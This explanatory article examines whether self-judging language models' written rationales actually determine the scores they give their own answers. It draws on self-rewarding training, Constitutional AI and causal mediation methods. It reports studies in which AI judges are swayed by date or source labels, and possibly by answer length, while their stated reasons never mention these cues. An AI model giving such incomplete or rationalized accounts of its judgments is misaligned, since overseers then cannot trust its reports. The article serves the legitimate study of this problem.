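# Whether a self-judging language model's stated reasons determine how it ranks its own answers

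## How a self-judging model writes reasons, scores and training data

A self-judging language model grades its own answers and then learns from the grades. The model writes several answers to a request, and for each one it writes a short assessment followed by a numerical score. A program compares the scores and keeps a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one.

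Self-judging grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those comparisons, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that the supply and quality of human comparisons limit this method, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the language model. They proposed using one model both to write the answers and to score them.

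A judge is any language model that scores or compares answers on request. Its rationale is the text in which it states its reasons, a score is the number it gives to one answer, and a verdict is its choice between answers. The preference ranking is the order in which scores or verdicts place the answers. The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

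When a model writes "addresses the question but gives no example" above a score of 4, that sentence may well be the reason for the score. But the model could also have arrived at the 4 from the answer alone and written a sentence to suit it, and the text would look the same either way. How the model generates text settles only part of this question.

### Why the order of reasons and score matters

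A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position $t$, it computes a probability $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for every token $y_t$ in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, $y_{<t}$. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

For a judge, $x$ contains the grading instructions, the user's request and the answer under review. If the judge writes a rationale $r$ and then a score $s$, the score comes from $P(s \mid x, r)$, so the rationale is an input, like the prompt. If the judge writes the score first, the score comes from $P(s \mid x)$, and the rationale cannot affect it because it does not exist yet.

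The answer is still in the input $x$ when the model produces the score, and it can influence the score by a route that does not pass through the rationale $r$ (a bypass). The formula doesn't specify how much each route contributes. At one extreme, the score depends on $r$ alone. At the other, $P(s \mid x, r)$ equals $P(s \mid x)$ whatever the rationale says, so the rationale has no effect on the score. Writing the reasons first therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that the rationale drives the score, in the sense that changing what the rationale says would change the score accordingly.

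### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of judging, then ran the loop.

In each round, a separate, fixed model writes new user requests. The model in training samples four answers to each request, with enough randomness that the answers differ. It then grades its answers one at a time, using a prompt that doesn't identify them as its own. If it treats its own answers differently from other text, the difference must come from features of the answers.

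The grading prompt sets out a scale on which points add up to five:

- one point for relevant information, even if incomplete;
- another for addressing a substantial part of the question;
- a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way;
- a fourth for a direct, comprehensive and well-organised answer in the voice of an AI assistant;
- a fifth for an expert answer that fits the request and contains nothing extraneous.

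The judge must then "Briefly justify your total score, up to 100 words" and conclude with the score in a fixed format. Taken literally, the first instruction calls for the judge to defend a total it has not yet written down, rather than to deliberate before choosing one. The rationale still comes before the score in the text, so it can influence the score on either reading.

The form of the scale strongly affected how often the judge agreed with human raters. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt from earlier work that describes five quality levels and has the judge pick one. A model not yet trained on examples of judging ordered pairs of answers as human raters did 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt and 26.6% with the other. Both prompts call for under 100 words of reasoning before the score, so the presence of a rationale cannot explain the gap. Yuan and colleagues attribute it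 to the additive scale breaking the task into smaller questions.

Because sampling is random, the same judge can give the same answer a 3 one time and a 5 the next. The loop therefore scores each answer three times, with a new rationale each time, and averages the scores. The answer with the highest average becomes the preferred member of a pair, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected member. If the two averages are equal, the loop discards the pair. Ties can greatly reduce the number of pairs. When Yuan and colleagues left out the examples of judging, the scores bunched at 4 and the first round yielded only 541 pairs, compared with 3,964 when the examples were included.

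Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), then trains the model on these pairs. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model that limits how far the new model drifts. Because DPO uses a simple loss function directly on the pairs, it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

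DPO receives a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. It does not receive the rationales, the scores or the margin between the scores. A rationale can therefore affect the next version of the model only by helping to determine which answers rank highest and lowest.

The new model then serves as writer and judge for another round, which in the second iteration produced 6,942 pairs. With GPT-4 as referee, the second model beat the first in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%, and the third beat the second in 47.7% and lost 12.5%. The model also became a somewhat better judge, with its agreement with human orderings rising from 78.7% to 81.7% over the three models. These figures measure answers and scores but not rationales, so a judge could reach 81.7% agreement even if its rationales had nothing to do with its scores.

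The average length of the model's answers more than doubled between the first model and the third. Yuan and colleagues point to a known correlation between length and estimated quality, and leave open whether the loop can reward the wrong thing. The grading prompt gives credit for comprehensive answers, so the longer answers might have deserved their scores, though the prompt also mentions conciseness. A judge that simply favored length could have produced the same trend while writing rationales about clarity and usefulness, and win rates would not show which had happened.

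### One round with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator, and the model writes four answers, A to D. The model then judges each answer three times.

| Answer | First score | Second score | Third score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |

The answers rank B, D, A, C from best to worst. The training pair uses B as the preferred answer and C as the rejected one, and leaves out A and D. The judge has written twelve rationales, but none of them is included in the training data.

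Averaging changes the outcome here. D would have been the preferred answer on the second scores alone, and B would have come first on the third scores alone, with the other three tied for last.

Suppose B's first rationale had mentioned a factual slip, and the judge had therefore given a 3 instead of the 5. B's average would fall to 3.67, D would move to the top, and the model would train on a different pair. If instead two of A's rationales had been harsher and each had lowered a score by one point, A's average would fall to 3.00. That is still above C's average, so the pair would stay the same. A rationale can therefore determine a score without changing what the model learns. Experiments can give different results for the same judge depending on whether they measure effects on scores or on preference pairs.

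### Comparing two answers in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human comparisons with a model's own before the self-rewarding loop was introduced. The method was used at Anthropic to train an assistant to be harmless. The assistant writes two responses to a prompt that is likely to elicit something harmful. A second model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, both responses labelled (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles drawn at random, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. The feedback model's prompt ends just before the letter of its answer.

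In the basic version, the feedback model writes no rationale. Bai and colleagues took the probabilities it assigned to (A) and (B) as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. If (A) gets 0.7, the training label records a 70% preference for (A). They collected 182,831 such labels, mixed them with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used that model as the reward in reinforcement learning. One model writes the answers and another compares them, so this is not strictly a self-judging model, but a self-judging model produces a verdict from a prompt in the same way.

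Bai and colleagues then had the judge reason step by step before choosing. On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, this made larger models significantly more accurate, and averaging over five samples of reasoning gave a further small gain. The reasoning text evidently affected the verdicts, but a gain in average accuracy does not show whether the reasons stated in the text determined any particular verdict.

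Having the model reason first also made its labels poorly calibrated and very confident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues traced this to the reasoning text, which typically states which option is better. Once the model has written that (A) is less harmful, the letter that follows is almost certain to be (A). They therefore clamped the probabilities, so that a label of 0.98 becomes 0.60 if the permitted range is 0.40 to 0.60. Without clamping, the trained assistants learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues found that a range of 0.20 to 0.80 improved results slightly and 0.40 to 0.60 improved them further, although they describe these comparisons as qualitative.

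The near-certainty here comes from the last step, where the model more or less copies a conclusion it has already written, so it doesn't show how the model reached that conclusion. The self-rewarding prompt has the same weakness, because a rationale that ends by awarding four points nearly determines the score of 4. Agreement between a rationale's closing sentence and the score below it is therefore weak evidence that the earlier sentences affected the score.

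An earlier stage of the same project is more directly relevant because the model comments on its own answers. It writes a response, criticises it according to a principle, and then revises it. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's revisions were generally less harmful, even though its criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did about as well when asked to revise without criticising first. The parallel is loose, since the model produces a rewritten answer rather than a score.

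### Short rationales and long reasoning traces

The judge's output includes a rationale of up to 100 words. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, a much longer working text that comes before the visible output. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the developers of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarded it for correct final answers and for enclosing its thinking between tags. Neither reward directly graded the content of the thinking. The developers thus selected for traces that lead to correct answers, and a trace can do that without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

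When a "thinking" model acts as a judge, it writes a trace $t$, then a rationale $r$, then a score $s$, which comes from $P(s \mid x, t, r)$. The trace may already contain the verdict, in which case the rationale could summarize the trace accurately without having its own effect on the score. If an experimenter edits only the rationale, the score may stay the same simply because the trace is unchanged.

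In ordinary conversation, the DeepSeek-V4 models drop earlier reasoning traces whenever a new user message arrives, according to DeepSeek's 2026 report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*. If a user then asked why an answer got a 4, the model would write its explanation without access to its original reasoning.

### Recent systems that train on their own judgments

The same report says that, for tasks no simple rule can check, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the network that writes the answers, which now also evaluates them against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both skills together. DeepSeek claims that the model's reasoning becomes part of the evaluation and makes the scoring highly robust. But the scores could be robust even if the stated reasons often left out what determined them. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already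 described using the model's own judgments, combined by vote, as feedback on open-ended questions. Voting over six judgments raised that model's average on RewardBench, a test of whether a judge picks the better answer, from 87.0 to 89.6.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 ranks its own answers to creative and open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), it uses several kinds of rubric, some written by human annotators, and can weigh them against its "internal priors" unless a rubric is mandatory. The written criteria alone therefore do not determine the verdict. To keep K2's judgments accurate, the developers continually update the judge with results from tasks whose answers they can check. K2's training objective also compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, so middling answers affect training too, unlike in the self-rewarding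 loop.

A self-judging model doesn't have to write a rationale. The judging prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) lists helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other factors, but the model only has to output the letter of the better response. A model that does this without thinking first produces no stated reasons to examine.

More recent work applies self-judgment to agents, which are models that carry out long, multi-step tasks. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a programming agent compares pairs of its own successful attempts and picks the one with better debugging and editing behaviour. Its verdicts matched those of an outside judge, Kimi K2.5, with a macro F1 of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random guessing between two equally common verdicts would score about 0.5. Agreement fell somewhat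 at later checkpoints, though the trained agents kept improving.

*DRACO* (2026) ran a cleaner comparison by sending recorded judging prompts, word for word, to the model in training instead of to GPT-5.4. The model in training did only one of the judge's three tasks well. These results probably understate how well the self-judging version in *DRACO*'s main results agrees with GPT-5.4, because that version makes three calls with thinking and this comparison used single calls without it.

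## What it means for a stated reason to drive a score

Let $X$ stand for the answer under review (together with the request and the grading instructions), $R$ for the rationale and $S$ for the score. When a judge writes its reasons first, the answer can influence the score along two routes:

$$X \to R \to S \qquad \text{and} \qquad X \to S$$

On the route through $R$, something in the answer leads the judge to write a sentence, and that sentence affects the score. The answer can also affect the score directly, which is the bypass, and both routes can operate at once.

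Reading rationales next to their scores can't show whether the rationales affected the scores. A muddled answer tends to get a critical rationale and a low score, but $X$ could produce both even if $R$ had no effect on $S$. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) make this point about models that fill in a checklist before giving a grade. The grade may match the checklist perfectly and still come from a shortcut in the input. To test for this, they edited the checklist but not the input, and found that the grade often failed to change to match.

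The same procedure defines driving. Keep the answer $x$ fixed, replace the rationale $r$ with a different one $r'$, and let the judge go on to the score. Writing $do(\cdot)$ for a value that the experimenter sets, the effect of the replacement is

$$E[S \mid x, do(R=r')] - E[S \mid x, do(R=r)].$$

The rationale drives the score if replacing the rationale changes the score in the direction the new text supports. If the score rises when the rationale becomes critical, the text has affected the score, but the score hasn't followed the reasons.

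Language models make the experiment unusually easy, because an experimenter can paste $r'$ into the judge's output and have the model continue from there. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) stress in *State over Tokens* that the tokens are all a model carries from one step to the next. It rebuilds everything else from the text each time. The judge therefore keeps no separate memory of its original reasons once they are replaced. Its score can still bypass $r'$, however, because the judge can assess the answer again from $X$.

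The self-rewarding loop scores each answer repeatedly, which is a small experiment of the same kind. If harsher rationales for the same answer reliably come with lower scores, the rationale text must be causing the difference, since $X$ is the same in every run. But the effect might come only from a closing sentence that states the score. To test whether the reasons affect the score, an experimenter has to change them and remove any such sentence.

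Measuring how much of the influence takes each route is harder. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, observes that holding the intermediate variable constant isolates a direct effect, but that no variable can be held constant to isolate an indirect one. His solution is to combine one value of the cause with the intermediate value that would have followed from another. A later paper with the same main title, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), restates this in symbols. For a judge, this combination means leaving answer A in the prompt and pasting in the rationale the judge wrote for answer B.

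Suppose a judge gives answer A a 4.0 and answer B a 2.0, each with its own rationale. With B's rationale pasted in instead, A gets 3.5, so the effect through the rationale (the natural indirect effect) is −0.5. With A's rationale pasted in, B gets 2.5, which is 1.5 below A's original score, so the effect that bypasses the rationale (the natural direct effect) is −1.5, most of the two-point difference.

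The two effects add up to the total here, but they don't always. For example, a judge might mark an answer down only when the answer is weak and the rationale mentions the weakness. Either swap alone would leave the score at 4.0, so both effects would be zero, but making both swaps would still lower the score by two points. In that case, no single percentage can express how much the rationale contributes.

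This applies unchanged to a self-judging model. The same network writes the answer, $R$ and $S$, so its tendencies may affect all three, but the experiment holds the answer fixed.

### One sentence, four possible histories

Suppose a judge reviews an answer about bread going stale, writes "The answer never explains what happens to the starch", and gives it a 2. The criticism is accurate, but it could relate to the score in any of the following ways.

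It may drive the score. If an experimenter replaces it with praise for a full explanation of the starch, the judge gives a 4.

A stated reason may correctly report the cause of a score without affecting the score. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 2 and writes that the answer lacks an explanation. The missing explanation lowers the score directly and also leads the judge to write that sentence. Replacing the sentence would leave the score at 2, while adding an explanation to the answer would raise it.

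The stated reason may be a rationalization. Suppose the judge actually marks down short answers. Then replacing the sentence doesn't change the score, and neither does replacing part of the answer with an equally long explanation of the starch. Padding the answer does raise the score.

In a mixed case, the answer's shortness leads the judge to write a criticism, which then lowers the score. The rationale drives the score but doesn't mention the shortness that prompted it. If the answer explained the starch but were just as short, the judge would criticize something else.

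| The sentence about starch | Score after praise replaces the sentence | Score after the answer explains the starch at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| drives and reports | 4 | 4 |
| reports only | 2 | 4 |
| drives only | 4 | 2 |
| rationalizes | 2 | 2 |

In the second test, the judge writes a new rationale, because if a sentence in the old one drives the score, keeping it would hold the score at 2. Real judges will rarely produce such clean numbers, and one rationale can mix several kinds of reasons. Researchers often use "faithfulness" for both columns, although a judge can pass one test and fail the other.

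### What the order of reasons and score settles

A reason the model states after the score can't have driven it, but it can still correctly report what did, so it isn't necessarily a rationalization. When the model states the reason first, only an intervention can show whether the reason drove the score.

*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) compared scores written before the reasons with scores written after them. Four GPT models rated 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). With one output format, an early GPT-4 version gave a mean score of 3.13 when it wrote only a score, 3.26 when it wrote the score and then its reasons, and 5.34 when it wrote the reasons first. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the earlier text influenced the score, which fits the size of the jump.

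Chen and colleagues also note that the reasons were similar whether the model gave its reasons or its score first. Similar complaints accompanied scores about two points apart, so a reader could not have recovered the score from the complaints alone. The effect varied between models. A later GPT-4 version gave 7.54 with reasons first and 7.69 with the score first. On one dialogue set, the differences shrank when the researchers removed some special grading rules from the prompt.

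A request for reasons can affect a score even when the reasons come after the score, because the request is part of $X$. In that later GPT-4 version, the mean score rose from 6.74 to 7.69 in one output format and fell from 8.18 to 7.55 in another when the prompt asked for reasons after the score. A difference between scores given with and without a rationale is therefore weak evidence of the rationale's effect unless the prompts match.

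A score can also shape the reasons given for it. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) examined models that received a suggested score before reviewing research. When the suggestion raised a score that had been too low, the review also became more positive about the work. The suggestion came from outside the model, but a judge's own early words could plausibly have the same effect. If a rationale opens with "This is a strong answer", the rest may be a justification of that verdict, even though the numerical score comes last.

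A judge also doesn't need to write reasons first to score well. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to grade short continuations, and the model's scores agreed better with human annotations when it gave the score before the explanation. This doesn't generalize to every judge, but it does mean that accurate scores are poor evidence that reasons produced them.

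### What a rationale says and how much text it adds

Writing a rationale gives a model more steps of computation before it outputs a score. That could change the score even if the words were meaningless.

Extra tokens can improve a model's answers even when they state no reasons, though the evidence comes from arithmetic and factual puzzles. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 counting tokens between question and answer raised a Kimi model's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task that requires adding two recalled facts. Fifty dots raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%. The same filler did not help when placed before the question, presumably because the model had not yet seen what it had to work on. None of these tasks involved judging, so the size of any such effect on scores is unknown. But the possibility makes it hard to interpret the simplest experiment,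 which deletes the rationale and checks whether the score changes, because deletion removes both the reasons and the extra computation.

Researchers have designed controls that keep the amount of text constant. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) replaces each rationale with a run of blank "think" tokens as long as the average rationale in the dataset, between 32 and 55 tokens. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), which studies how models persuade each other, matches the length of every sample exactly and fills the space with padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion. The repeated conclusion would be especially useful for testing judges. If repeating "this answer deserves a 4" for 100 words had the same effect as a real rationale, the stated reasons would add nothing to the conclusion.

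A judge rarely sees a page of random tokens, so filler may make it behave oddly. A better comparison uses two fluent rationales of similar length that argue in opposite directions. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) gave people and language models arguments for and against candidate answers and compared their plausibility ratings before and after. Argument length had only a weak linear relation to the ratings, so length alone is unlikely to explain the changes, although the raters were reading arguments they hadn't written.

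Even a successful swap doesn't show whether the model uses the words in their ordinary sense. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure for computing the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 instead, subtract 10 from each number whenever it reads them, and still compute the sequence correctly. The result depends on the written numbers, but an observer who read them literally would misunderstand the calculation. Similarly, "well organised" in a judge's rationale might stand for "long". There is no particular reason to think that a given judge works this way, but two edits together would help to find out. If the score depends on what the rationale means, paraphrasing the rationale should leave the score roughly the same, and reversing its meaning should change the score.

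A rationale can change how certain a judge is, as well as the score itself. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines how judges distribute probability across the possible scores. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time, writing a brief explanation first cut the distribution's average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039, on scores rescaled from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge committing to one line of reasoning. As in Constitutional AI, though, the narrowing could come from a sentence in the explanation that states the conclusion.

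Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, apply the idea of a matched control inside the network. They take the model's internal activations at the positions of the reasoning text, overwrite them with activations from a run without reasoning, and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls ($\Delta_{\text{reason}}$). They then do the same at an equal number of random positions elsewhere ($\Delta_{\text{control}}$). Apart from safeguards against very small values, their index for a given layer is

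$$\text{mediation} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{reason}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{reason}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}},$$

and they define bypass as one minus this index. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a mediation of 0.5.

Their index is related to the bypass route $X \to S$ but doesn't always match it. A network may copy information from the reasoning to other positions in an early layer. Overwriting the reasoning positions in a later layer would then change nothing, and the index would show full bypass even though the text had mattered. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn of this.

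### A formal condition that a driving rationale would violate

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, offer a definition that involves no intervention on the rationale. They write $r$ for the judge's ranking, $e$ for its explanation and $X$ for the features of the texts that count as evidence. As a standard formalization of a faithful explanation, they give

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X).$$

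In other words, once the evidence is known, the explanation does not change the probability of any ranking. Tapwal and colleagues take this to mean that the explanation neither adds a spurious signal nor reflects a hidden influence. They call systematic violations of this condition rationalization bias.

They do not raise the objection to this condition, but it follows from how judges generate text. Suppose a judge compares two summaries many times, writing its explanation first, and prefers the first summary in 60% of runs. In a third of the runs, the explanation mentions a factual error in the first summary, and the judge then prefers that summary only 20% of the time. In the other runs, it prefers it 80% of the time. The preference depends heavily on the explanation even though the evidence never changes, so the equation fails. Under the formula, this judge would be classified as a rationalizer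 precisely because its explanation drives its ranking.

If the judge chooses first and then writes a paragraph praising its choice, anyone who reads the paragraph can still tell which summary won, so the equation fails again. The condition therefore can't distinguish a reason that produced the ranking from one that the judge wrote afterwards.

An explanation with no content satisfies the equation. If the judge always wrote "I considered both summaries carefully", the explanation would carry no information about the ranking, and the two sides would be equal. They are also equal if the same prompt always produces the same ranking and $X$ covers the whole prompt, because every probability is then 0 or 1. Tapwal and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, which removes random sampling, so the equation can fail in their setup only because $X$ leaves out part of the prompt, such as a label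 naming a summary's source.

The equation is probably meant to detect cases where labels sway the ranking and the explanation shows traces of them, so that the explanation predicts the ranking better than the evidence alone does. But an explanation that admitted "I preferred this summary because of its label" would also violate the equation, even though it would be accurate.

Tapwal and colleagues consider the equation too hard to verify directly, so they instead test whether rankings and explanations stay the same when irrelevant cues change. They describe this invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. However, a rationale can drive a score without it. For example, a misleading label could lead a judge to write harsher reasons, which could then lower the score. The judge would be unreliable even though its rationale was driving its score.

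### From scores to rankings

A self-judging model learns from the order of its answers, which is one step further from the stated reasons than the scores are. When the judge scores answers one at a time, each rationale concerns a single answer, so none explains why answer B beat answer A. If each answer's score is the average of three judgments, there are six rationales behind the comparison.

In an invented example, two judges each give answer A a 4.0 and answer B a 3.0. An experimenter then rewrites A's rationale to be critical and changes nothing else.

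| | A before | A after the rewrite | B | Order after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | A, B |
| Judge 2 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | B, A |

Both scores fell, as expected from the new text, so both rationales drive the score to some degree. Only the second judge's ranking reversed, because only its drop exceeded the one-point gap. Suppose A's 4.0 were the average of three scores of 4, each with its own rationale. Rewriting one rationale would lower Judge 2's average to about 3.47, and A would stay ahead. Rewriting two would lower it to 2.93, just below B.

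A change that moves every score equally has no effect on the order. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) varied the format in which models gave their scores and found that the level of the ratings shifted, while each model's rank order stayed largely the same. An experiment that reports only average scores can therefore overstate how much a change matters for training.

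A rationale can change a ranking even if it barely changes the scores, because the gap between two answers' scores may be tiny. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o's most probable score on a nine-point scale, without a rationale, and found ties in 17% of comparisons, compared with 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. Even a small effect from a rationale could break such a tie.

Answers from a single model are likely to be close in quality, and models judge them less consistently. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, checked whether a judge's separate scores agree with its direct comparisons of the same answers. GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement, 77.7%, when six different models had written the answers. Its agreement fell to 41.5% when Gemini-2.5-Flash had written all six. When Gemini-2.5-Flash judged its own answers, its scores and comparisons agreed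 only 31.5% of the time. A model's ranking of its own answers may therefore depend heavily on whether it scores them separately or compares them directly.

Direct comparison at least produces a rationale that mentions both answers. But ordering several answers takes many comparisons, and Feng and colleagues argue that judges apply different criteria to different pairs. When they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, the rate at which verdicts changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%. A judge may therefore base one verdict on the standard in its rationale but not apply that standard to the next pair.

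How much these small effects matter depends on which answers the training uses. If the rationales influence scores only weakly, the self-rewarding loop will often train on the same pair of answers anyway. Kimi K2's training also uses middling answers, so a shift of a few tenths of a point between answers with similar scores is more likely to affect what the model learns.

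## Whether judges mention the irrelevant cues that sway them

A researcher can test whether a judge's stated reasons include what produced its verdict by adding an influence whose effect is easy to measure and checking whether it appears in those reasons. This doesn't require editing any rationale. The researcher shows the judge two answers with false labels (say, "written in 2025" and "written in 1950") and records the verdict, then swaps the labels, keeps the rest of the prompt the same and runs the judge again. If the preference moves with the labels, the labels influenced the verdict, and a complete explanation of the verdict would have to include them.

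Suppose a judge compares two explanations of why bread goes stale. It picks the one labelled 2025 and writes that this explanation is clearer. After the date labels are swapped, it picks the other explanation, again for being clearer. Only the labels changed, so the two claims about clarity can't both be true. Neither rationale mentions the dates.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) traces the method to two papers on how models explain their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards particular answers and found that their step-by-step reasoning justified those answers without revealing the bias. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, and found that reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it.

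### Labels for an answer's date and source

*The Silent Judge* applied this method to GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The labels gave either a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown). The judges ran without random sampling.

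Marioriyad and colleagues report that on ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o's shift was 16 points and Gemini's was 4. Source labels usually mattered less, although GPT-4o favored a supposed expert over an unknown source by 18 points on ELI5, and Gemini favored "human" stories over "LLM" stories by 22. None of the rationales mentioned a label.

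*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some judges did mention the labels. The table gives the date-label results for five of the six judges, with shifts towards the newer label in percentage points.

| Judge | Shift on ELI5 | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift on LitBench | Rationales mentioning the date |
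|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates on ELI5, but their verdicts shifted about as much as those of GPT-4o and Llama, which never mentioned them. So mentioning a cue doesn't protect a judge from it. On the stories, Gemma and Qwen shifted nearly as much as on ELI5 but almost stopped mentioning the dates.

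The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the dates. Qwen had the largest shift, 74 points towards stories by supposedly educated authors, and mentioned education in 13% of its rationales. No judge mentioned the labels for the author's gender, but these had little effect, so leaving them out was not a fault in the rationales.

Some of these cues are arguably relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right, so a judge that can't check an answer might reasonably use either label. This argument is much weaker for stories. But even where the label is reasonable evidence, a rationale that leaves it out is incomplete, because the label influenced the verdict.

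### What 100 pairs can establish

Both papers define the shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap, but they compute it as the difference between two selection rates. If 40 of 100 verdicts flip towards the newer label and 10 flip away from it, half of the verdicts have changed, but the computed shift is 30 points. The published figures are therefore lower bounds on how many verdicts changed. Even when the shift is near zero, verdicts may have flipped in opposite directions.

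Neither paper reports significance tests. The usual test for paired verdicts (McNemar's test) compares the number of flips in each direction. With 100 pairs, a net shift of five points can't be significant at the 5% level, even if all five flips go the same way ($p \approx 0.06$). A net shift of seven would be significant if it came from seven flips against none ($p \approx 0.02$), but not if it came from ten against three ($p \approx 0.09$). GPT-4o's 30-point shift is significant under any pattern of flips compatible with its two selection rates.

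The large date and education effects are thus well supported. Both papers' ranking (expert, then human, then language model, then unknown) is much less certain at the bottom, where the preference for "LLM" over "unknown" is only two to five points in each comparison. These differences all favor "LLM", which is some evidence for that order, but the two papers give matching figures for GPT-4o, so they may not be independent evidence.

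Another problem is that the acknowledgment rates cover all rationales, not just those for verdicts that the labels changed. Gemma's 46% on ELI5 is 92 of its 200 rationales. If 37 pairs flipped, 74 rationales belong to those pairs. The 92 mentions could include all 74 or none, so the rate doesn't show how often Gemma acknowledged the date when it mattered. A rate of zero doesn't have this ambiguity. GPT-4o's verdicts changed on at least 30 pairs, and none of its rationales mentioned the labels.

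### The judges give the verdict before the reason

The most serious limitation of both studies is the output format. The prompt requires a record with two fields, the selected response followed by a brief reason. If the judges kept to this order, their written reasons could not have influenced their verdicts, and the experiments test only whether judges report the cues that sway them.

Having the judge write its reasons before its verdict wouldn't fix this by itself, because a label can lead the judge to write harsher reasons that determine the verdict without mentioning the label. The rate at which judges acknowledge the label therefore doesn't show whether their rationales determine their verdicts, even if that rate is 0% or 100%.

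Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the cues drive the judges' verdicts but that the judges don't mention them in their explanations. Their conclusion holds for these judges and this format. Someone who read only GPT-4o's rationales could not have discovered its preference for newer answers. Reading a judge's rationales is therefore a poor check for bias, at least when the judge writes them after its verdict.

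The stated reasons may still have been true. In up to 70 of the 100 ELI5 pairs, GPT-4o may have given the same verdict under both labelings, and its comments on the answers may correctly report why. Even in the pairs where the verdict flipped, clarity may have influenced the comparison, with the two answers so close that the label changed the result. The rationale would then be incomplete rather than a rationalization. Distinguishing the two would require varying the clarity of the answers as well as the labels, which neither study did.

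It is uncertain how much of this applies to a self-judging model. The self-rewarding prompt asks for a rationale before the score, and the answers being judged carry no labels. The experiments do show that a judge can give fluent reasons based on an answer's content even when something else changes its verdict, and judging its own answers would not obviously prevent this. But a judge could omit such influences much more or less often when it gives its reasons first.

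### Noticing a cue without using it

A mention also doesn't establish that the cue swayed the judge. With ethnicity labels on ELI5, Gemma mentioned the label in 25% of its rationales and Qwen in 46%, but their net shifts were 0 and −3 points. The judges may have dismissed the labels, for example by writing that the author's ethnicity is irrelevant, or flips in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Marioriyad and colleagues count mentions but don't report what the judges wrote about the labels.

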